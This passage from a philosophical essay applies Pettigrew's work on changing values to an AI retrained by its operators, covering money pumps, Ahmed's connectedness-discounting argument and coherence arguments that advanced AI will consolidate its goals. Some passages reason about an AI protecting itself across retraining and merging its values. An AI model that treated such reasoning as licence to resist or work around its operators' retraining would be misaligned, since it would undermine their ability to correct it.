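A similar worry arises about public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if those people judge the nudge legitimate. In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's objection that some nudges lead to experiences that change people's values. Those people will call the nudge legitimate afterwards, but only because their values have changed. The successor's approval would mean more if it came from something the successor had learned. If it had discovered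 that clinics did no good, for example, the present AI would want to know that too.

### How shifting weights lead to a sure loss

An agent whose weights change over time can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose the AI's operators will retrain it tomorrow to care only about libraries, whatever it does today. The current plan gives the whole of the next budget to libraries. The AI gives its present self 70 per cent of the weight and its future self 30 per cent, so today it scores the current plan at 0.65 and an even split at 0.707. It pays a contractor 1 per cent of the budget to switch to the even split.

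After the retraining, the new self has 70 per cent of the weight. Even after another fee of 1 per cent, it now prefers spending everything on libraries, by about 0.84 to 0.70, so it pays the contractor to change the plan back. The AI has returned to the original plan with 98 per cent of the money, so both selves would rather have left the plan alone.

Pettigrew accepts that his rule allows this. He gives the example of Aneri a few days into her police training. She favours her present self, so she prefers a future with some autonomy at work. Once she comes to value conformity, she will still favour her present self, so she will prefer a future with less autonomy. He shows that anyone who switches preferences between two outcomes is open to this kind of exploitation, whatever the reason for the switch.

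Fixed weights would prevent this exploitation. If each of the AI's two selves always had half the weight, the AI would prefer the libraries plan on both days and pay nothing. If the original self always had 70 per cent, the AI would pay once for an even split and keep it. But an agent needs a basis for choosing the fixed weights, and Pettigrew thinks the only principled choice is to weight all selves equally at all times. He is unwilling to require this because equal weights can alienate people from their own decisions.

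Arif Ahmed uses exploitation to argue against Parfit's proposal to discount by connectedness. In the earlier example, the AI's connection to its future falls to 0.34 after one day and then only to 0.25 after two. On Monday, a unit of funding on Wednesday matters to it about 74 per cent as much as a unit on Tuesday. By Tuesday, the Wednesday unit matters only 34 per cent as much as a unit on Tuesday.

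Suppose each unit does the same amount of good, and the AI expects 100 units on Tuesday and 100 on Wednesday. On Monday, it gives up 35 of Tuesday's units for 50 more on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it gives up 60 of Wednesday's units for 25 immediately. It ends up with 90 units on each day instead of 100. Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent whose discounting follows the same pattern every day can avoid this only by discounting at a constant rate. Ahmed concludes that discounting by connection is irrational.

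### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Ahmed's argument assumes that a rational agent discounts in the same way whatever the date, but Pettigrew rejects this. Someone who starts a new job or has a first child will remember that day vividly and be closely connected to who they are the next day, while an ordinary day leaves few memories and weak connections. It seems reasonable for the discount to reflect this difference. Pettigrew admits that this doesn't save Parfit's view from exploitation, because a person whose days are all alike would still discount in the way Ahmed describes.

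His main reply is that an agent can be exploitable without being irrational. He imagines someone who prefers a ticket to *Hamilton* over one to *In the Heights* in the morning, but has the opposite preference by the afternoon. A friend who charged for the preferred ticket each time could make this person pay twice and end up with a ticket that was free at the start. But that requires a particular pair of offers, which the theatregoer has no reason to expect. In his view, it is irrational to choose an option that is certain to be worse than another, but having preferences that would lead to such a choice in some possible situation need not be irrational.

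No other set of preferences would do better in every situation, either. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid the two payments. But if the only offer came in the morning, they would pick *In the Heights*, which the original person's morning self likes less.

Philosophers use a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. They would pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and would accept £4 in return for owing £10 if Andi is under six feet. If they take both bets, they lose £15 if Andi's height is between five and six feet, and £5 otherwise. Pettigrew agrees that these beliefs are irrational, but he thinks the possibility of a sure loss is not enough to show it.

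One way to complete the argument is to say that the bets reveal an inconsistency. This adds nothing in the theatre case, where the conflict between the morning and afternoon preferences is already known and the question is whether it is irrational. Another way is to average over all the bets a person might face. Mathematical results show that, however tall Andi is, some consistent set of beliefs would earn more on average than the inconsistent set. But this calculation uses one fixed utility function to value the winnings. When the utilities themselves change, there is no single point of view from which to calculate the average.

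Pettigrew seems right to distinguish a bad choice from an attitude that could lead to one. His point that the damaging offers are unlikely is less reassuring for software, because a rival with a copy of the AI could test which offers it would accept at each stage and then make those. This risk gives the AI a practical reason to protect itself, perhaps by refusing to pay for changes it expects to reverse, but doesn't show that the AI's weights are irrational. The AI can also protect itself without giving up any of its values.

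If he is right that exploitation cannot show that a pattern of concern for the future is irrational, critics need another way to separate reasonable patterns from unreasonable ones. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time count as rational and others don't.

### Coherence as a reason to consolidate

The threat of a sure loss is also a common reason for thinking that advanced AI systems will unify their goals. A standard illustration is Omohundro's traveller, who keeps paying to go round the same three cities. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) holds that such arguments suggest some pressure towards coherent preferences, but don't show that advanced AI must have them.

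*There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The essay defines a dominated strategy as one that is worse than an alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Coherence arguments appeal to supposed theorems of this kind. Well-known results do show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by a utility function, but a further argument is needed to show that an agent whose preferences break those conditions will lose something.

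It is also unclear why an incoherent agent should treat its losses as a reason to reform. Suppose an AI is indifferent between one library and one clinic, and also between one clinic and two libraries. It could trade two libraries for a clinic, then the clinic for one library, without objecting to either trade. An observer would say that it had lost a library. But the AI could equally say that it had made two fair trades, and it is not obvious why it should revise its preferences because of the first description and ignore the second. If its preferences allow it to rate becoming more coherent as an improvement, they may also allow it to rate becoming less coherent as one.

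This doubt is strongest when the agent's preferences provide no stable standard for judging a loss. It is weaker for the contractor's fees, because the old and new selves both wanted the 2 per cent of the budget that the AI gave away. An AI whose rates alternate from day to day also has a shared standard, since all its selves would score higher if it merged its values. That is a good reason to merge even if nobody ever tries to exploit the AI.

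None of this gives the AI with fixed rates a reason to drop clinics. Its present preferences already fit one utility function, so nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades while it keeps them. Dropping clinics would reverse its preference between an even split and a libraries-only budget. A contractor who knew this was coming could charge it to switch from one budget to the other before the change, and to switch back afterwards.
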